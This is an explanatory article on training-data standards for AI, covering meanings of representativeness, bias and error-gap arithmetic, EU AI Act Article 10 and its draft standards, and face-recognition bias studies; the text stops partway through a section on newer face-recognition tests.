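# Training-data standards for AI safety: representativeness, bias and ethical sourcing requirements, and their limits

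## What training-data standards ask for and how data shapes a model

Training-data standards set requirements for the data that developers use to build AI models. Some are laws, such as Article 10 of the EU AI Act, which requires representative data for high-risk systems. Others are technical standards from standards bodies or voluntary practices that researchers propose. These standards exist because a modern model learns most of its behaviour from examples rather than from rules that developers write, so changing the data is an obvious way to start changing the behaviour.

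### How a model learns from data

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. A simple statistical model has a handful, while a large language model has billions. Training means finding good values for these parameters. The developer feeds in an example and compares the model's output with the label, which is the answer attached to that example. In a set of old loan applications, the label might be whether the borrower repaid. The developer then adjusts the parameters slightly to bring the output closer to the label. Repeating this many times lowers the model's average error over the whole dataset.

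The word "average" matters a good deal for what follows. Suppose that group *g* makes up a share *p* of the data and that the model's error on that group is *E*. Training then pushes down the total

$$E_{total} = \sum_g p_g E_g$$

A group with 1% of the examples has 1% of the weight in the total error. If the group's error rate doubles from 10% to 20%, the total rises by 0.1 percentage points, and training will still move the model in that direction if improvements for everyone else lower the total by slightly more.

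Developers train large language models in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large general collection of text, much of it from the web. Nobody has to label this text, because it already contains the next word. Post-training is all later training that shapes how the model behaves, usually on smaller datasets chosen by the developer, such as answers that people have written or rated. Most of a model's capabilities (its knowledge and skills) come from pretraining, while post-training strongly influences its dispositions (what it tends to do). The division is rough, since pretraining data affects both.

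Developers also split data into training, validation and test sets. The model learns from the training set, and the developer tunes it on the validation set and holds back the test set to measure the result. The split guards against overfitting, which the final draft of a data-quality standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2024) defines as fitting the training data too precisely and failing on new data.

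A system can score well in testing and still perform poorly in use. Developers usually split one collection at random into training, validation and test sets, so the test set resembles that collection but may not resemble the clinic or city where the system will run. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, quote the statistician David Hand, who says the assumption that future cases will look like the training data is "perhaps more often incorrect than correct".

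### Five kinds of requirement

Most training-data standards combine some of these:

- Representativeness, meaning that the data reflects a stated population or setting. A bank that lends nationwide should not train its credit model on applicants from one city.
- Examination for bias. An employer that uses past hiring decisions as labels checks whether those decisions favoured men.
- Provenance and consent, meaning a record of where the data came from and on what terms. A company that collects voice recordings keeps each speaker's agreement on file.
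- Exclusion of harmful content. The developer of an image generator removes sexual images of children before training.
- Documentation. The creators of a dataset publish who collected it, how, and for what purpose.

### The meanings of "representative"

Representativeness sounds the most technical of these five and is probably the least settled. When Anders Nicolai Kiaer proposed representative sampling to the International Statistical Institute in 1895, he meant that a sample should be a miniature of the population. Some colleagues thought the idea dangerous. By 1934, Jerzy Neyman had applied the word to the method of drawing the sample instead. A sample could be out of proportion, so long as the statistician knew each person's chance of selection and could weight the results. Chasalow and Levy, who trace this history, find that the ambiguity has carried over into machine learning, where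 "representative" can mean proportional to a population, equal across groups, or inclusive of every relevant kind of case.

A dataset can meet one of these and fail another. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 recordings to build a speech recogniser for a town where 90% of adults speak one language, 9% a second and 1% a third. Recordings in the ratio 900, 90 and 10 are proportional, but 10 recordings are too few for the recogniser to learn the third language. About 333 recordings of each language are balanced, but they don't match the town's population. And if all the recorded speakers of the third language are young men in quiet rooms, the balanced set still doesn't cover the range of speakers and conditions in which the recogniser will be used.

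Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, turned the competing ideas into things one can measure. "Reflection" is likeness to the population, which they gauge by the distance between two distributions. "Coverage" is variety, for which one measure is Shannon entropy:

$$C = -\sum_i s_i \log s_i$$

Here *s* is the share of the sample in each category, and the score is highest when all the shares are equal. (They add a third concept, single examples that typify a group, which matters less for regulation.)

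They then compared reflection with coverage on US census records from California. The task was to predict a person's income from nine facts, including age, education, hours worked and race. They drew two kinds of sample, each of about 31,300 people, from the same pool of about 156,500. The reflection sample kept the population's proportions across 54 combinations of age, sex and race. In the coverage sample, people with unusual combinations of traits had a higher chance of selection. They fitted a linear regression to each sample and compared the predictions for White Californians, who made up 62.2% of the data, with those for Native Americans, who made up 0.9%.

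| Measure | Reflection sample | Coverage sample |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of race categories (entropy) | 1.184 | 1.820 |
| Average squared error in California | 0.7915 | 0.8321 |
| Gap between the groups in predicted income | 0.2401 | 0.1637 |
| Gap after allowing for true income | 0.0017 | 0.0010 |

The proportional sample gave better predictions on average, but the varied sample gave smaller gaps between the groups. The model trained on the varied sample also did better in 41 of the 50 other places tested (the other 49 states and Puerto Rico), with an average improvement of 4% across all 50.

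The gap in predicted income does not measure error, and a model can shrink it by getting worse. A model that predicted the same income for everybody would have no gap, either before or after allowing for true income, so the second measure does not rule out this problem. Its figures are also tiny for both samples. Linear regression is inflexible, and a more flexible model might fit the majority and the minority at once and lose less accuracy in doing so. The experiment does show that two samples from one population, each "representative" in a reasonable sense, can produce models with different strengths.

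People who build datasets mostly use "representative" to mean coverage. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard read 108 papers that introduced datasets at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021, and found the idea of coverage in 61% and the idea of a miniature in 14%. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, uses a different scheme that divides representativeness into variety, dataset size, level of detail and balance between the classes to be predicted. A larger dataset therefore scores higher on one component, regardless of whom it includes.

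Even the proportional meaning of representativeness, which looks the easiest to check, can't always be checked. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) points out that no one can demonstrate that a sample represents a population whose distribution is unknown. A census may supply that distribution for a credit model, but it is hard to say whether a general-purpose chatbot's population is its users, the people it talks about, or everything anyone might ask.

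### Bias in a dataset and error gaps in a model

A dataset is biased when it departs systematically from what it ought to record. An error gap is a difference in a model's error rate between two groups of people. Rules about data usually target bias in the hope of reducing error gaps, but either can occur without the other. A speech dataset with far too many left-handed speakers is biased, but a recogniser trained on it will probably work equally well for left- and right-handed people, because handedness does not affect speech. Conversely, a perfectly proportional dataset can produce a large error gap, for the reason in the formula above.

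Chasalow and Levy note that "representation bias" can refer to a sample whose groups are out of proportion to the population, or to a small group's worse results from a sample that is in proportion. Oversampling the small group fixes the second problem but makes the sample disproportionate.

Some bias also remains however the data is sampled, because the data accurately records an unjust world. In the 1880s, American life insurers charged Black applicants the standard rate for two-thirds of the standard benefit. They justified this with mortality figures from the 1870 census, taken five years after the end of slavery. Activists mainly argued that past death rates could not be used to predict future ones, and that Black applicants had a right to equal treatment regardless, rather than disputing the count. Inspecting the census data would not have settled either point.

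A developer who wants to find an error gap between groups has to oversample small groups for testing, whatever the training set looks like. In a proportional test set of 1,000 people, a group that makes up 1% of the population has ten members. If the model's true error rate on that group is 10%, the developer will see no errors on it about one time in three. With 1,000 members of the group in the test set, the measured rate would usually be within two percentage points of the true rate.

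### Datasheets and the ISO/IEC 5259 series

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) is one of two efforts that gave the field much of its current vocabulary. It borrows an idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet describing its operating characteristics and test results. It lists questions for a dataset's creators in seven groups: motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing and labelling, uses, distribution, and maintenance. Creators explain what the labels are and how to split the data. If the dataset is a sample of something larger, they say whether it is representative and how they checked. If it concerns people, they say whether those people consented and whether they can withdraw consent.

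A datasheet requires only that a dataset's creators answer its questions. There is no pass mark, and creators may skip questions that do not apply. Gebru and colleagues say that a datasheet is not proof of what a dataset contains. NeurIPS required documentation for the 2021 papers that Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard read, but ten of the 108 still claimed to be representative without justification. One dataset of questions about time had a datasheet that called it "representative of all the possible temporal-sensitive information".

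The ISO/IEC 5259 series, which ISO wrote with the International Electrotechnical Commission, is more formal. Part 2, from November 2024, sets out measures of data quality. An organisation using it selects the characteristics that matter to it, picks a measure for each, sets its own numerical or judgement-based acceptance criteria and reports whether the data meets them. This can be done for training, validation or test data, or for the data the system processes in use. Part 3, which ISO (2024) published in July of the same year, covers the management of data quality but defines no detailed process, methods or metrics. Two companies could therefore both follow the series and hold their data to very different thresholds.

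The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted Part 2 unchanged in May 2025. That edition, ISO (2025), lists balance, diversity and representativeness separately in its contents, which at least distinguishes the three terms. The EU must also cite a standard in its Official Journal before companies that follow it are legally presumed to comply with the EU AI Act.

Few people use the measures in practice, according to *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics* (Jung, Restat and colleagues, 2026). Most of the measures are ratios: the number of items that meet a requirement, divided by the number to which it applies. The difficulty is in counting the items that meet the requirement. For example, a related ISO standard measures "syntactic accuracy" by counting the accurate values but does not explain how to tell whether a value is accurate. Jung and colleagues sorted the measures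 by what it takes to compute them. A program can calculate several of the balance measures directly, but these cover properties such as image brightness and resolution. They placed the representativeness ratio among the measures that need an expert's judgement and cannot be automated.

They wrote software for 20 of the other measures and showed that both the scores and a model's performance fall as errors accumulate in the data. This is useful for monitoring, but it is little evidence of how errors in training data affect a model, because they trained the model on clean data and corrupted only the test data.

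### From the rule to less harm

Every training-data standard assumes that the rule will change the data, that the changed data will change the model, and that the changed model will do less harm. If any of these assumptions is false, the rule fails to achieve its purpose. The ten cases that follow test these assumptions.

A company can meet the wording of a training-data standard without changing its dataset. Documentation rules are especially vulnerable to this because a developer can accurately describe a bad dataset and keep using it. These rules work only if someone reads the description and acts on it.

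By 2026, AI safety researchers had come to see curating pretraining data as a powerful way to control a model's capabilities and dispositions, partly because of experiments that filter dangerous knowledge out of the data. They also consider it the hardest safeguard to remove from models whose parameters anyone can download. But the experiments are expensive and slow, and filtering web-scale text in many languages is error-prone. How a dataset's contents affect the resulting model's behaviour is also still poorly understood, so a rule-maker who wants a particular behaviour often cannot yet know which data to require.

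Whether a model causes harm also depends on who uses it and for what purpose, and a more accurate model can serve a bad purpose better. Rules on provenance and consent do not rely entirely on this chain from data to model to use, because they also protect the people in the dataset directly, however the model turns out. These rules can also conflict with representativeness requirements. Chasalow and Levy warn that when a company is told its data lacks some group, it may respond by collecting more data from that group, and that this collection can become surveillance of the people least able to refuse it.

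## The EU AI Act's rule that data be representative and examined for bias

Article 10 of the EU AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, requires data to be representative and examined for bias. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but no company has yet had to follow Article 10. In July 2026 lawmakers postponed it until December 2027 at the earliest, partly because the technical standards meant to supply its detail were late. With no results yet, the rule can be judged only from its text, the draft standards and some arithmetic.

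### Which systems the rule covers

Article 10 applies to high-risk AI systems. Its duties fall on the provider, meaning the company or public body that develops a system (or has it developed) and markets or uses it under its own name. Some systems are high-risk because they are intended for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include employment, credit, education and welfare (Napolitano, 2026, *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*). Others are high-risk because they are safety components of products, such as medical devices, that need an outside assessment under the laws listed in Annex I.

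Many AI systems fall outside this rule. The Act does not cover systems built only for scientific research or for military use. A general-purpose chatbot is not high-risk merely because it is powerful, although the developer of the underlying model must separately publish a summary of its training content. A provider may also conclude that a system with a purpose listed in Annex III poses no significant risk. The provider must then document that assessment and register the system, and authorities can ask to see the document.

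The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), an amending law of July 2026, narrowed the scope a little further. A component that only adds convenience or improves efficiency no longer counts as a safety component. The Omnibus also moved machinery under its own product law, to which the European Commission must add matching requirements by August 2028.

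Article 10 is written for providers who know their training data, so it is hard to apply to some modern systems. For example, a small company that builds a CV-screening tool on another firm's large language model controls its own fine-tuning and test data but usually can't inspect the pretraining text.

For high-risk systems that involve no training, such as those that apply rules written by experts, the duties cover only the test data.

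### What a provider must do with its data

Paragraph 2, in the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, lists eight matters that a provider's handling of data must cover. For a company building a tool that ranks job applicants, they might look like this:

- Design choices, such as whether the tool learns from past hiring decisions or from later performance reviews.
- Collection and origin. The company records where the CVs came from and, because they are personal data, why someone first collected them.
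- Preparation, which includes labelling, cleaning and updating.
- Assumptions about what the data measures. "Was hired" is a poor stand-in for "could do the job" if past recruiters were prejudiced.
- Whether enough suitable data is available.
- Examination for biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to illegal discrimination.
- Measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases.
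- Gaps in the data that prevent compliance, and ways to fill them.

The duty to examine data for bias emphasizes feedback, where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. If a hiring tool ranks older applicants low and the employer therefore hires few of them, the next version will learn from records with even fewer successful older applicants.

Paragraph 3 requires training, validation and test sets to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also have appropriate statistical properties, including for the groups of people on whom the provider intends the system to be used. For the hiring tool, those people are the applicants rather than the recruiters who operate it. A provider can meet these requirements with a combination of datasets, so data from one may fill a gap in another.

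The provider must judge all this against the system's intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The provider therefore chooses whom the data should represent when it specifies that use. A company that sells a tool for ranking nurses in Austria needs data on Austrian nurses, but it needs far more if it advertises the same tool for all jobs across the EU.

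Paragraph 4 also requires data to reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the system will be used, to the extent that its purpose requires. A ranking tool trained on German CVs may rank Portuguese ones inaccurately even if the two groups of applicants have the same mix of ages and sexes. This requirement is closer to asking that data cover the conditions of use than that it match the makeup of the population.

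Article 10 mainly regulates the data and the provider's work on it. It does not limit how much a model's error rates may differ between groups. A provider may examine its data, find a bias and take appropriate measures, and still have a model that makes more mistakes about one group than another. Ordinary discrimination law still applies to that model.

### How many people are sufficient

The word "sufficiently" has no number attached to it. For test data, at least, one can work out a reasonable number.

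Take a lender whose credit model makes mistakes about 10% of the time for an ethnic minority that makes up 2% of its customers. The lender wants to measure this error rate to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence. For a random sample, the number of people it needs from the group is approximately

$$n = \frac{z^2\,p(1-p)}{m^2} = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.10 \times 0.90}{0.02^2} \approx 865$$

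Here *p* is the error rate, *m* is the margin, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. If the test set has the same proportions as the customers, those 865 people are 2% of it, so the lender needs 865 / 0.02 = 43,250 people in total.

| Test set | Members of the minority | Margin on a 10% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 people, proportional | 100 | ±5.9 points |
| 43,250 people, proportional | 865 | ±2.0 points |
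| 172,900 people, proportional | 3,458 | ±1.0 point |
| 1,730 people, half from the minority | 865 | ±2.0 points |

A proportional test set of 5,000 people is representative in one sense, but it contains too few people from the minority to measure their error rate precisely. If the lender measures a rate of 10% for the minority, the true rate could easily be 5% or 15%. The lender could therefore pass its own bias test despite a fairly serious bias.

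Oversampling the minority avoids this. A test set of 1,730 people, half of them from the minority, measures the minority's error rate as precisely as a proportional set 25 times its size. To estimate the error rate for all customers, the lender weights the minority half at 2% and the other half at 98%. This test set would fail under a proportional reading of "sufficiently representative" but pass under a reading tied to the purpose of a test set, which fits better with the duty to detect bias.

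Even 865 people per group may be too few, because the lender probably cares about the gap between two groups' error rates, and both rates are uncertain. If each is about 10%, measuring the gap to within two points takes about 1,729 people from each group. The test set must also be larger if the provider examines combinations of traits. If women are half of the minority, they are 1% of customers, and a proportional test set with 865 of them would need 86,500 people.

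All these figures apply to measuring a model's performance. There is no similar formula for how many examples from a group a model needs to learn to serve that group well, because the number depends on the model and on how much the group differs from everyone else. A standard could therefore set a defensible minimum for test data much more easily than for training data. Even a large test sample doesn't help if its labels are wrong, because the provider would then be measuring the model's agreement with errors.

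### Using sensitive data to look for bias

To find 865 members of an ethnic minority, the lender must know its customers' ethnicity. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, tightly restricts the use of such information. Its "special categories" of data, set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, cover a person's race or ethnicity, political views, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genes, health, sex life and sexual orientation, and biometric data used to identify someone. Sex and age are not among them, so a provider can compare error rates for men and women under the ordinary privacy rules. Ethnicity and disability are harder to study. Van Bekkum (2024), in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, analyses this as a conflict between non-discrimination law and data-protection law.

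Article 10(5) of the original Act dealt with the clash by letting providers of high-risk systems use special categories of data to detect and correct bias. The Omnibus deleted that paragraph and put a broader permission in a new Article 4a. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) keeps the old conditions, all of which a provider must meet.

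The lender would first have to show that no other data would work, including synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones) and anonymised data. It would have to limit reuse of the ethnicity data, protect it with up-to-date security and replace names with codes. Only authorised staff bound by confidentiality could see the data, and the lender would have to document their access. It could not pass the data to anyone else. It would have to delete the data once it had corrected the bias or the retention period ended, whichever came first. Its records would have to explain why using the data was strictly necessary.

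These safeguards reduce the risk that a record of people's ethnicity leaks or is used for another purpose, but they also make good testing harder. An outside auditor would seem to count as another party, so the lender might have to run every ethnicity test itself. Once it has deleted the data, it can't rerun the same test on next year's version of the model without collecting the data again. Customers could refuse to provide it, because Article 4a permits the use of sensitive data but does not oblige anyone to hand it over.

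Article 4a covers providers of high-risk systems, the organisations that use those systems (deployers), and providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. An employer that buys a ranking tool could, for instance, check how it treats disabled applicants. The European Parliament and the Council justified extending the rule beyond high-risk providers by pointing out that bias can arise from the way an organisation uses a system, and that systems outside the high-risk list can also do harm. Their example is a tool that scores applications for public permits or licences, which could exclude some groups from public services. Article 4a does not require these additional providers and deployers to look for bias. If they use sensitive data to do so, that use must again be strictly necessary, and the bias must be likely to endanger health or safety, damage fundamental rights or lead to illegal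 discrimination.

Finding a bias is also easier than removing it. *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, cautions that an organisation with data on ethnicity may still be unable to build a system that doesn't discriminate. The lender may learn that its model makes twice as many mistakes about one group but have no good way to fix it.

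### When the duties begin

Most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Under the Omnibus, they apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to products covered by Annex I. The European Parliament and the Council said they delayed the duties mainly because standards and other guidance were late, and because member states were late in setting up the national authorities that will enforce the rules. They wanted Article 4a to apply sooner so that providers could lawfully start looking for bias while preparing for these duties.

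If a provider lawfully sells one unit of a system before the relevant deadline, it can generally keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale with training data that nobody has examined under Article 10. This probably matters more for simple scoring models, which may run unchanged for years, than for language-model products, which developers change often.

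### The two draft standards

In May 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the Act, and their joint committee, JTC 21, is responsible for the work. According to slides from the Council of the European Union, the original deadline was April 2025, and the Commission later moved it to August 2026. Following the standards will be voluntary, but there is a strong reason to do so, because following a harmonised standard (one cited in the Official Journal) brings a presumption of compliance.

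Two of the draft European standards (prefixed "prEN") deal with Article 10. According to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), prEN 18284 covers the creation and management of datasets, with metrics and methods for judging whether they are representative, relevant, complete and correct. The other, prEN 18283, covers the assessment and treatment of bias in data and in design choices such as the algorithm.

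Davenport (2025), convenor of the working group responsible for both drafts, outlined them more fully that June in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*. The dataset draft was to cover data from planning and collection through annotation (labelling examples) and release to retirement. It would also deal with data poisoning, in which someone plants material in the data to change a model's behaviour, and with whether test examples are independent of the training data in meaning. A test question that only rewords a training example would make a model look better than it is. The bias draft was to give examples of bias, set requirements for managing it, and describe how to assess it and reduce it in raw data and annotations. It also had a part on reducing the impact of remaining bias.

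Davenport acknowledged that the group was not writing a standard for Article 10(5), the conditional permission to use sensitive data, because the article was not a requirement, there was little earlier work to build on, and the committee lacked the expertise. Davenport also asked how anyone would standardise phrases such as "strictly necessary". That phrase and the condition that other data would not suffice are now in Article 4a, so a company that wants to use ethnicity data still has to interpret them.

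The group also wanted help with measures of bias, dataset governance and the data life cycle. The gap in bias measures is the most serious for Article 10, because a provider can't examine data or a model for bias without deciding how to measure it.

### What the bias draft would require

By late 2026 the bias draft, as Napolitano describes it, required providers to identify the groups at risk, starting from the grounds of discrimination in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, such as sex, ethnic origin, religion, disability and age. For each risk, they had to choose a metric and justify it. They also had to set how much error they would tolerate before they ran the test. They had to record all of this in a "bias profile" in the system's technical documentation. The burden was on the provider to show that the system was acceptable.

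The draft leaves the choice of metric open because reasonable metrics conflict. Napolitano imagines 100 applicants with blue shoes, of whom 50 are qualified, and 100 with red shoes, of whom 20 are qualified. One measure of fairness is whether a hiring tool finds the same share of the qualified people in each group. Another is whether it wrongly recommends the same share of the unqualified. Suppose a tool manages both, with rates of 80% and 10%:

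| | Blue shoes | Red shoes |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified people recommended | 40 of 50 | 16 of 20 |
| Unqualified people recommended | 5 of 50 | 8 of 80 |
| Total recommended | 45 | 24 |
| Share of those recommended who are qualified | 89% | 67% |

The tool treats the groups equally by both measures, yet its recommendations are much less reliable for people in red shoes. It also recommends nearly twice as many people in blue shoes. To equalise either of those figures, the developer would have to give up equality on another measure. More representative data can make the tool more accurate for both groups, but as long as it still makes mistakes and the groups have different shares of qualified people, someone has to choose which measures to equalise.

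Requiring providers to fix their tolerances in advance stops a company from trying several metrics and reporting the one that makes its system look best. But the draft, as Napolitano describes it, sets no general limit on the size of a gap, so two companies could choose different metrics and tolerances for similar products. The ISO/IEC 5259 series has the same weakness.

The draft goes further than Article 10's rules on datasets by requiring tests of a system's output as well as its data, so a company could not rely on a well-balanced dataset alone. It only recommends testing real-world outcomes, so the mandatory tests would miss cases where an employer follows the system's recommendations for one group and ignores them for another.

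The draft's scope may also allow evasion. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the German standards body's summary of the draft, says its scope includes bias that the provider and deployer do not want "according to their specification of the AI system". A company may well specify behaviour that other people consider biased. In France, Facebook showed advertisements for preschool teachers to women 93% of the time and advertisements for mechanics to women 6% of the time, although the advertisers had not targeted either sex. Meta, Facebook's owner, argued that its algorithm simply aims to reach the people most interested, but the French equalities regulator found discrimination. A standard can't overrule discrimination law, but one that starts from the company's specification could miss cases like this.

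### Progress towards adoption

The working group planned to send both drafts to the Commission by 15 June 2026. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's standards authorities, still listed both as under development in July. CEN and CENELEC opened the bias draft for public comment in October. Some authorities already rely on the unfinished drafts. AESIA's *Data and data governance guideline*, from Spain's AI supervisory agency, lists both drafts and the ISO/IEC 5259 series as a basis for its framework.

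The Act's quality-management standard took roughly a year to go from consultation to legal effect. It went out for comment in late 2025, drew 1,288 comments and failed to win enough support from national members. After revisions and another vote, it became the first AI Act standard cited in the EU's Official Journal, on 14 October 2026. At the same pace, the bias standard would arrive in autumn 2027, only weeks before the duties in Annex III areas begin. Providers that wait for it would have little time to recruit test subjects, let alone collect new training data.

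In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided as an exceptional measure that AI standards could skip the final formal vote if the public consultation went well. In that case, the committee will address the comments in the next version of the standard. If the bias draft skips the vote, its first edition could take effect unchanged even if critics persuade the committee during the consultation.

### Whether standards bodies should settle what counts as bias

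Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, object that the Act hands difficult questions of value to standards bodies whose expertise is mainly technical. One such question is whether a hiring tool should recommend the same share of qualified applicants from each group or the same share of all applicants from each group. Like other critics, Davis and Schmidt argue that the standards bodies arguably lack the legitimacy to answer such questions themselves, but may never find agreement among groups with conflicting interests, because even specialists disagree about how to detect and reduce bias. The resulting standard could be too vague to help anyone or too rigid for the variety of AI systems and social values.

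In slides for a CEN and CENELEC (2026) event, the European Trade Union Confederation complained that only professional standard-writers can afford to take part in the process. It has a right to give opinions, which it described as having "limited teeth", but only the national standards bodies vote. However, CEN and CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act* records that the confederation proposed extra guidance on reducing bias during a five-week consultation on an earlier draft.

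A civil-society group took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. According to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* (2025), the group complained partly that the standards bodies need not disclose who takes part. The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the inquiry in November 2026 without finding maladministration by the Commission. However, she asked the Commission to seek more openness from the standards bodies, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

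Standards are still worth using. Davis and Schmidt accept that a law can stay general while experts work out the details and update them as technology changes. Standards also give companies legal certainty and make it easier to work with other countries. European standards bodies have an advantage over international ones because EU fundamental rights already rule out some answers, and these bodies don't need worldwide agreement on the rest. Without a common standard, every provider and every national authority would have to decide separately what "sufficiently representative" means.

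The Commission could write the rules itself, in what the Act calls common specifications. The European Ombudsman asked whether it would do so if the standards proved deficient. The Commission is more accountable to elected politicians than a standards committee is, but it would need many of the same experts and face the same conflict between metrics.

The bias draft avoids the dilemma by leaving the choice to providers. This weakens the criticism that a committee of engineers is deciding what fairness means for Europe, but it gives the decision to the companies with the most to gain from a lenient choice. Most providers in Annex III areas also assess their own compliance, with no outside audit. Authorities can read the bias profile, but the people a system ranks or rejects have no right to see it. Napolitano points out that the Facebook case came to light because the campaign group Global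 Witness investigated the platform.

A standards committee is well placed to require that a dataset include enough people from each group to measure the gap in error rates between groups to within two percentage points, and few would question its right to do so. But how large a gap is acceptable in hiring or lending is a political question. If providers keep making that decision, publishing the bias profiles would at least let other people challenge it.

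## Face analysis: balanced and consented image data

Face analysis software detects, classifies or recognises human faces. Researchers have long looked for differences in its error rates between groups of people, and some have trained the same model on differently balanced sets of faces. These experiments directly test the assumption, behind rules such as Article 10 of the EU AI Act, that changing whom the data includes makes a system fairer.

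Face analysis software does several jobs. A gender classifier labels a face as male or female. Verification checks whether two photos show the same person, as when a phone unlocks. Identification searches a database for a matching face, as in police investigations. Verification and identification can produce a false match, which treats two people as one, or a false non-match, which fails to recognise someone.

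### Gender Shades and the companies' response

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested gender classifiers from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one existing set of test faces and 86.2% of another, so a classifier could score well on either while doing badly on darker skin. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built a more balanced test set from photos of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. They graded skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use. The classifiers' error rates were at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men but reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women.

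All three companies released new versions within seven months. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test and found that error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. They also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out, and found error rates of 31.37% and 22.50% for the same group.

The contrast suggests that public criticism pushed the three companies to improve faster than they otherwise would have. It isn't conclusive, because the audited companies weren't a random sample and knew which test they had failed. The audits are good evidence for using balanced test data, but weaker evidence for using balanced training data, because they can't separate the effect of new training data from that of other changes to the software.

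### NIST's tests of face recognition

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the main public tests of face recognition. In 2019, it found that most algorithms performed differently across demographic groups. In verification, false matches were often 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. Some algorithms developed in Asia had no such large gap between Asian and white faces, so training data may matter, although NIST did not test causes. NIST also found that some highly accurate identification algorithms had no detectable gap in false positives.

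NIST last updated its demographic tables for verification in March 2025. According to *FRTE Demographics*, NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that the overall false match rate is 3 in 100,000 comparisons. It then compares the false match rates for 50 groups, defined by five regions of birth, five age groups and two sexes. The tables give the worst group's rate as a multiple of the best group's, so a buyer can compare products on this gap as well as on accuracy.

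A small false match rate can still matter a great deal in a search. Suppose that police compare a suspect's photo with 10,000 photos of other people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. If the search works as 10,000 separate comparisons, the chance of at least one false match is

$$1-(1-0.00003)^{10000} \approx 26\%$$

For a group whose false match rate is ten times higher, the chance is about 95%. (Some identification algorithms don't work this way, so NIST tests them separately.)

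The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to false matches, as of March 2026. One was of Porcha Woodruff, who was detained for 11 hours over a carjacking while eight months pregnant, although surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant. Either a more accurate algorithm or an officer who compared the footage with Woodruff might have prevented the arrest.

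Age estimation from photos, a related task, shows signs of progress. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported that average errors and demographic disparities were falling among the newest algorithms submitted to NIST at the time.

### Changing the racial make-up of a training set

In *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets* (2021), Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues varied the racial mix of a training set while holding its size constant. Each of their 89 mixes had 5,000 people and 18 photos per person. The people came from a dataset that sorts everyone into four categories, sometimes contrary to how they would describe themselves. The researchers trained a verification model on each mix, then tested it on 6,000 pairs of photos from each category. They measured bias as the variance in accuracy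 across the four categories, which is zero when all four accuracies are equal.

| Training mix | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Mean accuracy | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% each | 71.7% | 71.7% | 80.7% | 75.3% | 74.8% | 13.5 |
| 30% African, 23.3% each of the others | 73.0% | 71.8% | 79.3% | 75.2% | 74.8% | 8.2 |
| All African | 78.9% | 71.1% | 77.3% | 76.7% | 76.0% | 8.8 |
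| All Caucasian | 66.5% | 73.1% | 84.2% | 76.9% | 75.2% | 40.9 |
| 25% African, 75% Caucasian | 74.8% | 72.5% | 83.7% | 76.7% | 76.9% | 17.4 |
| 25% African, 75% Asian | 71.5% | 70.2% | 72.1% | 70.4% | 71.0% | 0.6 |

Training on all four groups equally left a gap of nine percentage points between Caucasian faces and both African and Asian ones. Training only on African faces gave a smaller variance and a higher average.

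The model trained on the mix with the lowest variance between groups, a quarter African and three-quarters Asian, was less accurate for every group than the model trained on the equal mix. It would still rank higher under a rule based only on the error gap between groups.

Small differences in the table deserve little weight. Elsewhere in the results, replacing about 84 of the 5,000 people changed the variance from 12.2 to 8.2, probably mostly by chance. The apparent advantage of 30% African faces over 25% could therefore be noise too. The nine-point gap that remains with equal numbers from each group is harder to attribute to chance.

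### Newer tests of balanced faces

Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning*, used a stricter measure. A border gate applies one threshold to every traveller, so they did the same and compared the groups' error rates with a Gini coefficient, as an international standard for biometric testing recommends:

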